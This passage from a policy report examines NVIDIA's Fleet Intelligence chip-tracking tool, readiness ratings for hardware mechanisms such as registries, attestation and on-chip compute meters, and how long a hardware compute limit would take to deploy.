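Foster has not published a text, so the most important choices are still open. He would have to decide whether the driver, the firmware or the chip's circuits check for a licence, who signs the licences, and whether an unlicensed chip stops completely or only runs slowly.

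### Fleet Intelligence is software

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that some overseas AI cloud providers must use its Fleet Intelligence tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

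The tool is a program that the customer installs, not a hardware limit. Before its release, TRT World reported that it uses the GPU's confidential computing features and estimates location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. The hardware makes the chip's identity hard to forge, but no lock bit forces the program to run. An administrator could remove it, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the accelerator would then slow down.

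The new requirement gives providers that want to keep buying from NVIDIA a strong incentive to report, because those that stop could lose access to future chips. A smuggler who already has the chips has much less to lose. NVIDIA also plans to check customers' sites after delivery, which should catch some chips whose owners never install the tool.

The requirement also moves NVIDIA away from its August 2025 position, when Reber defended optional, user-controlled monitoring tools, but it is still consistent with his opposition to hardware that can disable a chip.

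### How soon a hardware limit could arrive

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or advanced prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that only engineering remains. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, while a "speculative" one has no clear route to construction. These were the ratings in April 2026 for the mechanisms closest to a compute cap and its checks:

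| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Attestation combined with licences | Near-term on existing commercial features; requires R&D to resist determined adversaries |
| On-chip compute meter | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches in the chip's circuits | Requires R&D |
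| Remote slowing or disabling | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

El-Hadedy's WADJET prototype appeared seven months later, but it has no meter, so it would not change the rating for on-chip metering.

Transformer cites an estimate that a firmware-based system for checking a chip's location could take as little as six months, compared with two to three years for major changes to a chip's architecture. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and four more years to deploy it widely. On that estimate, if work began in January 2027, metered chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

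Deployment takes so long because old accelerators keep working. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had a limit, the older chips would make up only one-sixteenth of the total after four years, but they could still do as much work as before.

The delay also matters because a limit can reach most new accelerators only while a few companies make nearly all of them, and Ansari warns that this period may last no longer than the development work. If another manufacturer began selling comparable chips without a limit, buyers who wanted to avoid the limit could buy those instead.
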